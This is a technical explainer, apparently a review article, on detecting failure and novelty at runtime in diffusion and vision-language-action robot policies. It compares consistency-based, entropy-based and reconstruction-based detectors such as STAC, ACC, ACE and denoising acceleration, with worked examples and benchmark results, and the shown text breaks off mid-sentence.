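# Detecting failure and novelty in diffusion and vision-language-action robot policies

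## Generative robot policies and the job of a failure detector

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot senses, usually camera images and the positions of its joints. Many of today's policies are trained by imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task, often dozens or hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to reproduce their movements. A generative policy learns the distribution of movements that people made in a given situation and then samples from it, much as an image generator samples a picture.

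A generative robot policy produces a movement even in a scene it cannot handle, and nothing in the output shows that this movement is worse than any other. A failure detector is a second program that runs alongside the policy, monitors each attempt at the task (a rollout) and raises an alarm when the attempt looks likely to fail, so that the robot can stop or backtrack, or a person can take over.

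### How a policy turns noise into movement

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that much of the detection work builds on, using a method adapted from image generation. During training, random noise is added to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the current observation. The loss is the squared difference between the actual and predicted noise.

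At run time the process goes the other way. The policy draws a sequence $A^N$ of pure Gaussian noise, predicts the noise in it given the observation $O$, subtracts part of that prediction, and repeats:

$$A^{n-1} = \alpha\left(A^{n} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{n}, n) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network, $\gamma$ sets the size of each correction, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $z$ is a little new noise. After $N$ rounds, the result is a clean sequence of movements, $A^0$. The policy encodes the camera images once per prediction and reuses the result in every round, which saves computation. For real robots, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising rounds but generated movements with a faster sampler that needs only 10. Each prediction then took 0.1 seconds on a single graphics card.

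Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, has the network predict a velocity. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, mix a demonstrated sequence $A$ with noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions, $A^{u} = uA + (1-u)\varepsilon$, where $u$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action). The network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the action, $A - \varepsilon$. (The paper prints this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit its own update rule.) At run time the policy starts from noise and takes ten steps of equal length:

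$$A^{u+0.1} = A^{u} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{u}, O)$$

Suppose an action is a single number and the demonstrators always chose 0.6. If the starting noise is −1.0, the velocity is 1.6, so each step adds 0.16 and the action reaches 0.6 after ten steps. Real demonstrations vary, so different starting noise can lead to different actions. The starting noise is the only source of randomness in flow matching, whereas the diffusion update above also adds new noise in every round.

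Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that the likelihood of a chosen action is unknown for diffusion and flow policies, so a detector that needs to know how widely the policy's actions spread has to sample a batch of them and measure the spread.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

Unlike Diffusion Policy as Chi and colleagues built it, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes written instructions. Researchers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has learned from web data to connect images with text, and training it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs actions. In π0, the VLA that Black and colleagues describe, a VLM of 3 billion parameters handles the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" of 300 million parameters generates the movements by flow matching.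 They trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot operation. It predicts 50 actions at a time and can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second, so one prediction covers about a second of movement at full speed.

Other VLAs produce their actions differently. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, distinguishes them by the part that turns the network's internal state into movement. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into bins and picks a bin at every step, as a language model picks a word. π0-FAST describes a stretch of movement by its frequencies and outputs these as tokens. The paper on π0.5 (2025), a later model in the π0 line, is subtitled "a vision-language-action model with open-world generalization" (cited in *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling*, 2026).

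The difference matters for detection because models that output tokens also output a probability for each token, which a detector can use directly. π0 has no such probabilities. But all of these models compute embeddings, the internal vectors that represent a network's input, and a detector with access to the network can use them regardless of how the model outputs actions.

### Predicting sixteen actions and executing eight

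The relevant policies all predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, except for some VLAs that output one action at a time. The robot executes only the first part of the chunk before the policy predicts again, which control engineers call receding-horizon control.

Suppose the policy predicts 16 actions at a time and the robot executes the first 8. At step 0 the policy predicts actions for steps 0 to 15, and the robot executes those for steps 0 to 7. At step 8 the policy takes in a new observation and predicts actions for steps 8 to 23. Steps 8 to 15 now have two predictions each, one made before the robot moved and one made after. In general, if the policy predicts chunks of $h$ actions and the robot executes the first $k$ of each, consecutive chunks overlap by $h - k$ steps. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used 16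 and 8 for a simulated pushing task and 16 and 4 for their other tasks, which gives overlaps of 8 and 12 steps.

Policies predict actions in chunks to keep the robot's movement steady. If a policy samples each action separately and there are two ways around an obstacle, one action may belong to the left-hand route and the next to the right-hand route, so the robot jitters between them. Chunking makes the robot slower to react, because it finishes the part of the chunk it has begun before using a new observation. The overlap between successive chunks is also useful for failure detection, because a detector can compare what the policy planned earlier with what it plans now.

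### The detection problem

Agia and colleagues give the problem a formal statement that later work largely shares. A rollout may last at most $T$ steps. Write $\tau_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$ for everything the robot has observed and done up to step $t$. A failure detector is a function

$$f(\tau_t) \in \{\text{ok}, \text{failure}\}$$

whose output at step $t$ is a verdict on the end of the run: whether the policy, if it carries on for the remaining $T - t$ steps, will fail to complete the task. The detector has only the history to go on, and the aim is a correct verdict at the earliest possible step. In practice most detectors compute a failure score at each step, a number that rises as failure becomes more likely, and raise the alarm once the score passes a threshold.

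"Failure" here means that the task is not complete when time runs out. In Push-T, a simulated pushing task, a T-shaped block has to cover more than 90% of its target within 300 steps. In Close Box, two robot arms have to fold down three lids within 24 seconds. This definition gives each rollout a single label, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong, which would often be a matter of opinion. But it ignores how the robot completes the task, so a robot that damages a lid while closing the box still counts as successful. Agia and colleagues had to remove successful runs with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter, by hand before using the rest as examples of normal operation.

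### Scoring a detector

In an invented example of how the usual metrics work, a detector with a threshold of 5 monitors seven rollouts of up to 20 seconds each.

| Rollout | Outcome | Highest failure score | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 9 | 6 s |
| B | failed | 7 | 12 s |
| C | failed | 4 | none |
| D | succeeded | 6 | 9 s |
| E | succeeded | 3 | none |
| F | succeeded | 2 | none |
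| G | succeeded | 1 | none |

The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the detector flags at any point, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. The true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts that it never flags, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. A successful rollout counts as an error after a single false alarm, and longer tasks give the detector more chances to raise one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, here 0.71.

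Plain accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. The Close Box policy of Agia and colleagues succeeded in 91% of rollouts on boxes of familiar size, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 91% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. The table contains 12 such pairs, and the failed rollout scores higher in 11 of them, which gives 0.92. The exception is C, which scores lower than D. The same detector on the same seven rollouts therefore gets 0.92 by one metric and 0.71 by another. The difference is due to the threshold, since at 3.5 the detector would also have caught C without any more false alarms. *SAFE* reports its simulation results as ROC-AUC, whereas Agia and colleagues and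 Römer and colleagues report the rates at a fixed threshold, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout. For A and B it averages 9 seconds, or 0.45 of the longest allowed rollout. The average excludes C because the detector missed it. A detector could get a perfect detection time by raising an alarm at the first step of every rollout, so some researchers use metrics that reward early alarms only when they are correct.

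### Why the problem is hard

Human demonstrations contain several good ways to do the same task. In Push-T, the robot can often go round the block on either side, and Chi and colleagues show that their policy learns both routes but keeps to one within a rollout. Two samples from a policy that is working well can therefore differ widely. A detector that treated any wide spread of actions as a sign of failure would raise an alarm wherever the robot had a free choice. For this reason, Römer and colleagues argue against using variance to measure a policy's uncertainty. In their view, the measure should depend on whether each sampled action clearly belongs to one of the good options, however far apart those options are.

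Errors also compound. A slightly wrong movement leaves the gripper a little off the path of any demonstration, and the next prediction tends to be worse because it starts from a less familiar position. The errors can keep growing this way without any single step looking alarming. Agia and colleagues argue that standard checks on a single input or output miss these failures because the failure lies in a series of related errors.

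Failures also vary widely. In the four tasks that Agia and colleagues studied, the policies fail in four different ways. In Push-T, the block comes to rest over the target in the wrong orientation. In Close Box, the arms collide with the lids. In a third task, the robot should cover an object with a cloth but releases the cloth too early, in a smooth motion. In the fourth, the robot should push a chair under a table, but the chair swivels away. VLAs can fail in even more ways. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes them as highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and even to the phrasing of the instruction, with failures that designers may be unable to foresee. Römer and colleagues conclude that it is not viable to base a detector on labelled examples of failure, partly because there are too many kinds and partly because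 provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

*SAFE* takes the opposite side because a detector built only from successful runs tends to treat any departure from them as a failure. VLAs meet new tasks all the time, and in the evaluations that *SAFE* cites, they succeed on 30 to 60% of unseen tasks, compared with 80 to 90% of training tasks. A detector that flagged every unseen task as a failure would therefore be wrong in a large share of cases.

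### Novelty without failure, and failure without novelty

A situation is out of distribution, or novel, when it is unlike the data on which the policy was trained. Novelty and failure can occur separately. In the Close Box task, Agia and colleagues gave the policy boxes scaled beyond the sizes in its demonstrations, and it still closed the box in 41% of rollouts. It also failed in 9% of rollouts where the box was familiar in size and every other respect.

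The box was familiar at the start of the run, but a policy that knocks a lid askew can create a situation that no demonstration contains, so some of those runs may well have become novel before they failed. This is one reason novelty remains a tempting signal even for researchers who accept that it is not the same as failure.

### What a detector can watch

Some detectors check the policy's actions for successive chunks that are inconsistent with each other, or for sampled chunks that vary too much to indicate a clear course of action. Others measure how far the policy's embedding of the current observation lies from those in successful rollouts. A VLM outside the policy can monitor visible progress, judging from images of the run and a task description whether the robot will finish in time. Supervised detectors are trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures to recognise patterns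 inside the policy that accompany failure.

A detector can combine these views. Agia and colleagues use actions and visible progress, Römer and colleagues use embeddings and actions, and *SAFE* uses a VLA's embeddings to learn from past failures.

Researchers usually set the alarm threshold from successful rollouts, whatever signal the detector uses. They set it high enough that only a small share of those rollouts, such as 5%, would trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction turns this practice into a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms on similar successful rollouts, but it does not limit how many failures the detector will miss.

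## Disagreement between successive action plans

Where successive action chunks overlap, the policy has planned the same steps twice. If the scene develops in line with the earlier plan, the two plans should agree. Agia and colleagues liken such a policy to one with an internal model of how its actions change the world. In familiar situations the model is accurate, and the policy could equally have produced the new plan at the previous prediction. In unfamiliar situations the robot may end up in a state inconsistent with the earlier plan, and the new plan then differs from the old one. They hypothesize that large differences are associated with failure.

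This signal is useful because it depends on how the policy handles a scene rather than on how the scene looks. An oversized box looks unfamiliar throughout a rollout, but a policy that can still close it will usually keep to its plan. In the Close Box task, three detectors that measured only how unfamiliar the scene was raised a false alarm on every successful rollout with an unfamiliar box, while the consistency detector did so on 7% of them. The consistency detector also needs no failed rollouts or access to the policy's internals, and it works with any policy that samples overlapping chunks.

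### Comparing two batches of plans

Subtracting one plan from the other is an unreliable check of consistency when there are several good ways to act. In Push-T, one sampled chunk may go round the block on the left and the next on the right by chance, even though the policy's distribution over plans has not changed.

STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency, compares whole distributions instead. In Push-T it works as follows:

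1. At step 0 the policy samples 256 chunks from the same observation, and the robot executes the first eight actions of one of them.
2. At step 8 the policy samples 256 more chunks from the new observation.
3. STAC keeps only steps 8 to 15, which both batches cover. Each sample is now a list of 16 numbers, two velocities for each of eight steps.
4. STAC computes a statistical distance between the two batches and adds it to a running total, which serves as the failure score.

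Write $P_i$ for the overlapping steps as planned at prediction $i$, and $Q_{i+1}$ for the same steps as planned at the next prediction. After $j$ such comparisons the score is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}(P_i, Q_{i+1})$$

The distance $\hat D$ can be the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which asks whether samples from different batches resemble each other as much as samples from the same batch do. With $x, x'$ drawn from the old batch and $y, y'$ from the new one,

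$$\hat{D} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right)$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth $\beta$ sets how far apart two plans can be and still count as similar.

In a simple example, each plan is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and $\beta$ is 1. If both batches are split evenly between left and right, the distance is 0, even though individual samples often disagree. If the old batch is all left and the new one is all right, the distance is 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. If the old batch is evenly split and the new one is all left because the robot has started on the left-hand route, the distance is 0.49. STAC therefore registers some inconsistency even when a policy has only committed to one of its options.

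Agia and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how surprising samples from a distribution $p$ would be to someone who expected a distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence requires probability densities, which a diffusion policy does not supply, so each density is estimated by placing a smooth bump on every sample. The divergence is not symmetric, so it is large when the new plans include something absent from the old ones if $p$ represents the new plans, and when an earlier option has disappeared if $p$ represents the old plans. The choice of distance made little difference in Push-T, and all three versions exceeded 90% accuracy in Close Box.

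Adding up the distances lets STAC catch a policy that jitters slightly more than usual throughout, as well as one that makes a few abrupt changes. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the final totals in 50 successful rollouts. But the total can never fall, so a longer rollout gets a higher score even if it is no more erratic.

### What STAC catches and what it misses

In Push-T, STAC was the only detector in the comparison with a balanced accuracy above 90%, and its true positive rate was 95%. Push-T has several solutions, so it is a good test of the argument for comparing distributions. Agia and colleagues also tested a simpler detector that measures the distance from the chunk the robot was executing to the nearest of the new samples. Even with a whole batch of samples to compare against, this detector did worse in Push-T than detectors that ignore consistency over time. In Close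 Box with unfamiliar boxes, it raised a false alarm on 73% of successful rollouts.

Across all the Close Box rollouts in this test, with familiar and unfamiliar boxes, STAC reached an accuracy of 96%, detecting 99% of failures and raising no alarm on 94% of successes. Two other scores, which measure how well the diffusion model can reproduce its own actions after adding noise to them, were nearly as accurate, at 95% and 94%. Agia and colleagues suggest that Close Box offers fewer ways to act than Push-T, which would make the choice of measure less important.

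STAC's detection rate also depends on how often the policy replans. When the Push-T robot executed eight actions before each new prediction, STAC caught 95% of failures. With four actions it caught 78%, and with two it caught 61%. Little changes in two steps, so successive plans agree even when the rollout is going badly. The length of the predicted chunk mattered much less. In a separate test on Close Box, accuracy was 93% for chunks of 8 and 12 actions and 98% for chunks of 16.

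A policy can also fail while its successive plans agree. It may stall and keep predicting almost no movement, or carry an object to the wrong place. Agia and colleagues call these task progression failures, as opposed to erratic ones, and ran a second set of experiments with changes to the scene that mostly produce them. STAC caught only 44% of failures overall in these experiments, with 65% in Close Box and 12% in Cover Object, where the robots let go of the cloth too early. STAC leaves the gripper's open-or-close command out of its comparison, which may have contributed to the low Cover Object result because the mistake in that task is in that command.

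The 99% and the 44% therefore reflect the mix of failures in each test as much as the detector. Agia and colleagues define task progression failures partly by the policy's consistency, so STAC can be expected to score low on them. For this reason, they pair it with a VLM in a combined detector called Sentinel. Someone deploying a robot would need to know how often its policy fails erratically, which differs from task to task.

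### One sample instead of a batch

Sampling hundreds of chunks is practical for a small diffusion policy but slow for a large VLA, so several researchers have gone back to comparing single plans. *SAFE* includes a version called STAC-Single, which measures the inconsistency between one sampled chunk and the next. Rewind-IL, by Zheng and colleagues (2026), also detects failure from the discrepancy between overlapping chunks, and combines this online detection with what its subtitle calls "state respawning".

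The most fully described one-sample score is action chunk consistency (ACC). Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine it with a measure of unfamiliar features, but it can also work alone. ACC uses the predicted positions of the robot's hand along three axes. For each axis $d$ and each of the $m$ overlapping steps, it takes the gap between the old plan and the new one and divides it by $v_d$, a measure of how far the new plan moves:

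$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lvert a^{\text{old}}_{i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d} \rvert}{v_d}, \qquad v_d = \max\left(\max_i a^{\text{new}}_{i,d} - \min_i a^{\text{new}}_{i,d},\; v_{\min}\right)$$

Seligmann and colleagues call $v_d$ the average velocity, but the formula gives the range of positions that the plan covers. The minimum $v_{\min}$ prevents tiny fluctuations from producing huge scores when the robot is almost still.

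On a single axis, for example, the old plan's remaining positions might be 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the new plan's positions for the same steps 10, 11 and 12 cm. The gaps are 0, 1 and 2 cm, which average 1 cm. Dividing that average by the 2 cm the new plan covers gives a score of 0.5. If the new plan instead reverses direction, with positions of 10, 8 and 6 cm, the average gap and the range are both 4 cm, so the score is 1.0. The score is divided by the range because a centimetre of disagreement matters more when the robot is inserting a peg than when it is sweeping across the table. If the plan with the 1 cm average gap had covered 20 cm, its score would have been 0.05.

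The normalisation made a large difference for X-VLA, a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks with deliberately altered scenes. Seligmann and colleagues measure detection there by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives an area of about the share of rollouts that fail. On the suite of long tasks, normalisation raised ACC's area from 0.75 to 0.96 for X-VLA, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 for π0.5. On another suite, the area for π0.5 fell slightly.

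ACC then smooths the score over time, because a successful policy also changes its plan now and then:

$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \hat{s}_t$$

The smoothing constant, which is the weight given to each new value, is 0.1 according to the paper's appendix. A single reversal with a score of 1.0 therefore adds only 0.1 to the smoothed score, and this contribution fades with each later prediction. Starting from zero, the score would pass 0.5 only after seven such reversals in a row. Unlike STAC's running total, the smoothed score falls again once the plans agree.

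Smoothing partly answers the objection to single samples. STAC averages out chance differences by drawing many samples at one moment, whereas ACC averages over successive moments. A single switch between two good routes therefore barely affects ACC's score, and only repeated switching looks like failure. ACC and STAC performed almost identically on a real task that Seligmann and colleagues chose because it has several valid solutions. However, ACC can miss the same kind of failure as STAC, and Seligmann and colleagues note that their combined detector can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

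### An uneven record in later simulations

Other researchers have not consistently reproduced STAC's early success. In FAIL-Detect (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared several types of detectors on policies trained for a single task. According to *SAFE*, two detectors that learn what normal observations and actions look like performed best in that comparison, ahead of the consistency-based methods.

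*SAFE* makes the comparison on VLAs, using SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot setups, and ten long tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which LIBERO-Plus builds. STAC had only ten samples per prediction. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. "Unseen" tasks were held out when training the supervised detectors. The distinction matters less for STAC, which needs no such training.

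| Policy and benchmark | STAC, seen tasks | STAC, unseen tasks | STAC-Single, seen tasks | STAC-Single, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

On unseen tasks with π0-FAST, STAC beat every other detector in the study, including those trained on failures. With π0, it scored slightly below chance, which is best read as no signal. OpenVLA has no STAC result because it predicts one action at a time and so produces no overlapping plans to compare.

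Seligmann and colleagues found a similar split on LIBERO-Plus with 32 samples. Averaged over four task suites, STAC's area under the precision-recall curve was 1.00 for X-VLA, the best of six detectors, and 0.45 for π0.5, the worst. ACC scored 0.96 for X-VLA and 0.75 for π0.5. The paper's general claim that STAC detects failures better than ACC on this benchmark is therefore true only for X-VLA.

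Using ten samples instead of 256 surely adds noise, but it cannot be the main reason. Small batches differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution. In the left-or-right example, when the true distance is zero, the simplest MMD estimate averages about 0.10 with ten samples and 0.004 with 256. But ten samples were also enough for the best result on π0-FAST, and Agia and colleagues used only 32 in Close Box. On π0, a single sample did much better than ten.

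A constant threshold is a weaker explanation still. One fixed limit for a score that keeps growing may well be a poor choice, and it could hurt STAC in studies that report error rates at a single setting. ROC-AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve take every possible threshold into account, so a badly placed one cannot have caused the results above. (Each of these thresholds is still constant over a rollout, and one that varied with time might do better. But that limitation applied to STAC-Single as well.)

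Rollout length matters more for a running total. The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout when it succeeds and runs a failing one to the time limit, so a score that only grows can separate failures from successes by duration alone. *SAFE* removes this advantage by scoring all LIBERO rollouts of a task at the length of that task's shortest rollout. This makes the test harder for STAC, but it applied to both π0-FAST and π0, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

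Policy architecture does not seem to explain why STAC works well in some cases and poorly in others. π0-FAST outputs tokens and π0 uses flow matching, which could account for STAC's different results on those two policies. But X-VLA and π0.5 both use flow matching, and STAC was near perfect on X-VLA and poor on π0.5. On the real-robot tasks of Seligmann and colleagues, the order reversed, and STAC did better on π0.5 in five tasks out of six. In the simulations of Agia and colleagues, the diffusion policies shared an architecture, yet STAC's true positive rate ranged from 12% to 99%.

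An explanation based on how each policy fails fits the evidence better. In the *SAFE* experiments, most of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO occurred because its actions became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions, which is the behaviour STAC is designed to detect. The reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv sometimes missed an object but still went through the motions of placing it, which can happen without any change of plan.

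Even so, the type of failure cannot fully explain STAC's results. STAC-Single reached 0.69 on the same π0 rollouts where STAC found nothing, and ACC did far better than STAC on π0.5, so the plans did contain detectable inconsistency. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that STAC counts commitment to one plan as inconsistency. ACC compares the new plan only with the one the robot was executing, so a robot that has started left and continues left scores zero, whereas STAC also counts the abandoned plans to go right. This is plausible, but ACC also uses normalisation and smoothing, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

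The bandwidth $\beta$ may also explain why STAC scored close to chance on π0. Agia and colleagues adjusted it to each task, while *SAFE* reports a fixed value of 1. If $\beta$ is much too small for the usual distance between two chunks, every pair of samples counts as completely different, and MMD gives nearly the same value at every step whatever the policy does. STAC would then score close to chance on rollouts of equal length. Rescoring the same rollouts with a different bandwidth could test this conjecture.

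## Uncertainty in the actions sampled at one moment

The actions a policy samples at one moment can also reveal a problem, even without an earlier plan to compare them with. If many chunks sampled from the same observation fall into a few distinct groups, the policy has probably learned a few ways to continue, but if they scatter, it has probably learned none. A score based on this scatter also works for policies that execute a whole chunk before predicting again, whereas STAC doesn't because it needs consecutive chunks to overlap.

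### Variance and entropy

Variance, the most obvious measure of scatter, can rank two policies in the wrong order. It is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose each action is a single number and a policy samples eight of them. In a scene with two good routes, four samples are −1 and four are +1. The mean is 0 and every sample is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1.

In another scene, the policy has no clear course, and its samples spread evenly between −1 and +1. If that range is divided into eight equal bins with one sample in the middle of each, the variance is only 0.33, even though this is the scene where the policy is undecided.

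Entropy gives the opposite ranking. It depends on the share $p_c$ of samples in each bin $c$, and not on how far apart the bins are:

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy is 1 bit when the samples are split evenly between two bins, and 3 bits when eight samples each fall in a different bin.

Entropy still rises with the number of good options. Six equally likely routes have an entropy of 2.6 bits, the same as actions scattered aimlessly and evenly over six neighbouring bins. Entropy is a better measure than variance when the options are few and clearly separate, which Römer and colleagues argue is usual in robot demonstrations.

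### Action-chunk entropy

Römer and colleagues use entropy in a score called action-chunk entropy (ACE), the action-based half of their detector FIPER. At each prediction the policy samples a batch of between 30 and 256 chunks, depending on the task. ACE takes the predicted positions of the robot's hand and treats each step of the chunk separately. Along each axis it divides the stretch between the lowest and highest sample into bins, whose width is a fixed fraction of the range that actions covered in successful rollouts. The bins on the different axes combine into cells. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of samples in cell $c$ at step $i$, a chunk of $h$ steps scores

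$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\left(-\sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}\right)$$

With 32 samples, a step adds 0 bits to the score if all the samples fall in the same cell and 5 bits if each falls in a different cell. An eight-step chunk therefore scores between 0 and 40 bits. ACE then sums the scores of recent predictions so that one uncertain moment does not trigger an alarm.

ACE bins the samples separately at each step because a histogram of whole chunks would need far too large a batch to fill its cells. This loses information about how each sample moves from one step to the next. Samples that keep to two steady routes can get the same score as samples that cross back and forth between them, if each step has the same number of samples in each cell.

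On five tasks, ACE alone averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for STAC. ACE did much better at sorting blocks (0.65 against 0.48) and at folding a rope into a pretzel (0.82 against 0.67), although the rope test had only 20 rollouts. The two tied in Push-T, and STAC was better at pushing a chair.

ACE missed fewer failures than STAC but raised more false alarms, a difference the averages hide. ACE flagged 92% of failures and 44% of successful rollouts, while STAC flagged 52% of failures and 17% of successful rollouts. This is partly because of their thresholds. For each detector, Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the time window that best combined accuracy with early alarms, and the type they chose for ACE was more sensitive than the one for STAC. They chose these settings by performance on the same tasks, so all the figures are probably a little optimistic.

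ACE may also miss failures when people demonstrated the task in many slightly different ways, as Römer and colleagues acknowledge. Entropy is then high even when the policy is succeeding, which raises the threshold.

### Token probabilities

With VLAs that output tokens, a detector can skip the sampling and take the entropy of the token probabilities or the perplexity of the chosen tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j\right)$$

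Here $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th of $n$ chosen tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every chosen token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means it was as uncertain as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely ones.

These measures did poorly in the *SAFE* experiments, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.54 to 0.62 on unseen tasks, possibly because token entropy doesn't reflect how much the candidate actions differ. A model that splits its probability equally between two neighbouring bins, which produce almost the same movement, has the same entropy as one that splits it equally between left and right. Averaging over tokens may also hide uncertainty about a single decisive choice, such as when to close the gripper.

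### Reconstructing the chosen action

Diff-DAgger (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2025) uses the policy's training loss as a failure score. The detector adds noise to the action the policy has chosen and measures how well the policy can remove it. Since the policy learned to remove noise from demonstrated actions, a large error suggests that the scene or the action is unlike the demonstrations. The two scores that nearly matched STAC in Close Box are also based on this loss.

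Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, adapted the method to flow matching. In the notation used earlier for π0, their version takes the chosen chunk $A$, draws $K$ pairs of noise $\varepsilon_k$ and mixing proportion $u_k$, and averages the error in the predicted velocity:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert v_\theta\big(u_kA+(1-u_k)\varepsilon_k,\,O\big)-(A-\varepsilon_k)\right\rVert^2$$

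Each pair requires another pass through the part of the network that generates actions. Using 32 pairs adds 32 passes to the ten that a typical flow-matching policy uses to produce the chunk. That is still fewer than the 320 passes ACE needs to sample 32 chunks. A graphics card can run many of these passes in parallel, but they still take up computing power that the policy could use.

The score can also be high in a familiar scene. Suppose demonstrators chose −1 and +1 equally often, and the added noise completely hides the chosen action. The network's best prediction is then 0, and its squared error is 1 even though it has learned the task perfectly. At high noise levels, the loss therefore behaves much like the variance of the demonstrated actions.

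### The bend in the path from noise to action

Rao and colleagues also propose a score that needs no extra passes. Their starting point is what the velocity in flow matching represents. At a point $A^u$ on the way from noise to action, a perfectly trained network heads for the average of all the final actions that are still possible:

$$v(A^u,O)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A\mid A^u,O]-A^u}{1-u}$$

If only one action is possible, this average stays fixed, so the path is straight and the velocity is constant, as in the earlier example where the velocity was 1.6 at every step. If several actions are possible, the average shifts as the sample moves toward one of them, and the path bends or changes speed.

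The score, called denoising acceleration or accel, adds up the changes in velocity over the first $p$ steps and divides by the average speed:

$$\text{accel}_p=\frac{p\sum_{t=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_t-v_{t-1}\rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

Suppose the possible actions are −1 and +1 and the starting noise is 0.5. The first velocity is −0.5, because the average of the two actions is 0. In later steps, +1 becomes the more likely outcome, so the velocity turns positive and ends at about 1.57. Over ten steps, accel is about 2.6, compared with 0 for the straight path.

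But this policy can take either of two good routes, so accel has the same flaw as variance. Accel is designed to resemble variance, and Rao and colleagues prove that, for small spreads, its expected value grows in proportion to the variance of the possible actions. They also compare accel with the spread of resampled chunks in 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and find a positive rank correlation in all of them, from 0.38 to 0.83. The correlation is usually higher without the last steps, where dividing by $1-u$ magnifies small errors, so the detector leaves out the final step.

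The main test covered four flow-matching VLAs on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. All detectors used the same alarm rule, calibrated on 50 successful rollouts with a target false alarm rate of 10%. The table gives the average, lowest and highest true positive rates over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Detector | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
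| accel | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| STAC, 32 samples | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| ACE, 32 samples | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Diff-DAgger, 32 draws | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Accel's lead over STAC comes almost entirely from one combination, in which π0.5 executed its whole chunk before predicting again, so STAC had no overlapping actions to compare. Without that combination, both average 0.68. Accel still requires no extra computation, and it came close to a supervised detector of the *SAFE* type, which averaged 0.68 after training on 16 successes and 16 failures.

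The argument against variance makes it harder to explain why accel beat ACE. The alarm rule probably helps. It keeps a running total that grows only while the score exceeds its usual level in successful rollouts by some margin, so a brief rise at a fork in the route has little effect. In one successful rollout that Rao and colleagues examined, accel rose sharply several times without triggering an alarm. In a failed rollout, a pitcher slipped from the gripper, accel stayed high, and the alarm followed several chunks later.

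On GR00T N1.7, one of the four VLAs, however, ACE detected more failures than Accel on both benchmarks. That model was badly undertrained on LIBERO, and Rao and colleagues suspect that its velocities were too irregular for a bend to be a reliable sign of failure.

### Separating ignorance from variety

Sampled actions can differ because the demonstrations contained several good actions or because the policy has not learned what to do. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, which matters most for detecting failure in unfamiliar scenes.

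A single model finds it hard to tell them apart. *LM-X* (2026), a paper on explainable VLAs, makes the point that diverse samples may reflect either valid alternatives or unpredictable control. It trains the policy to output a variance alongside each velocity, using the loss

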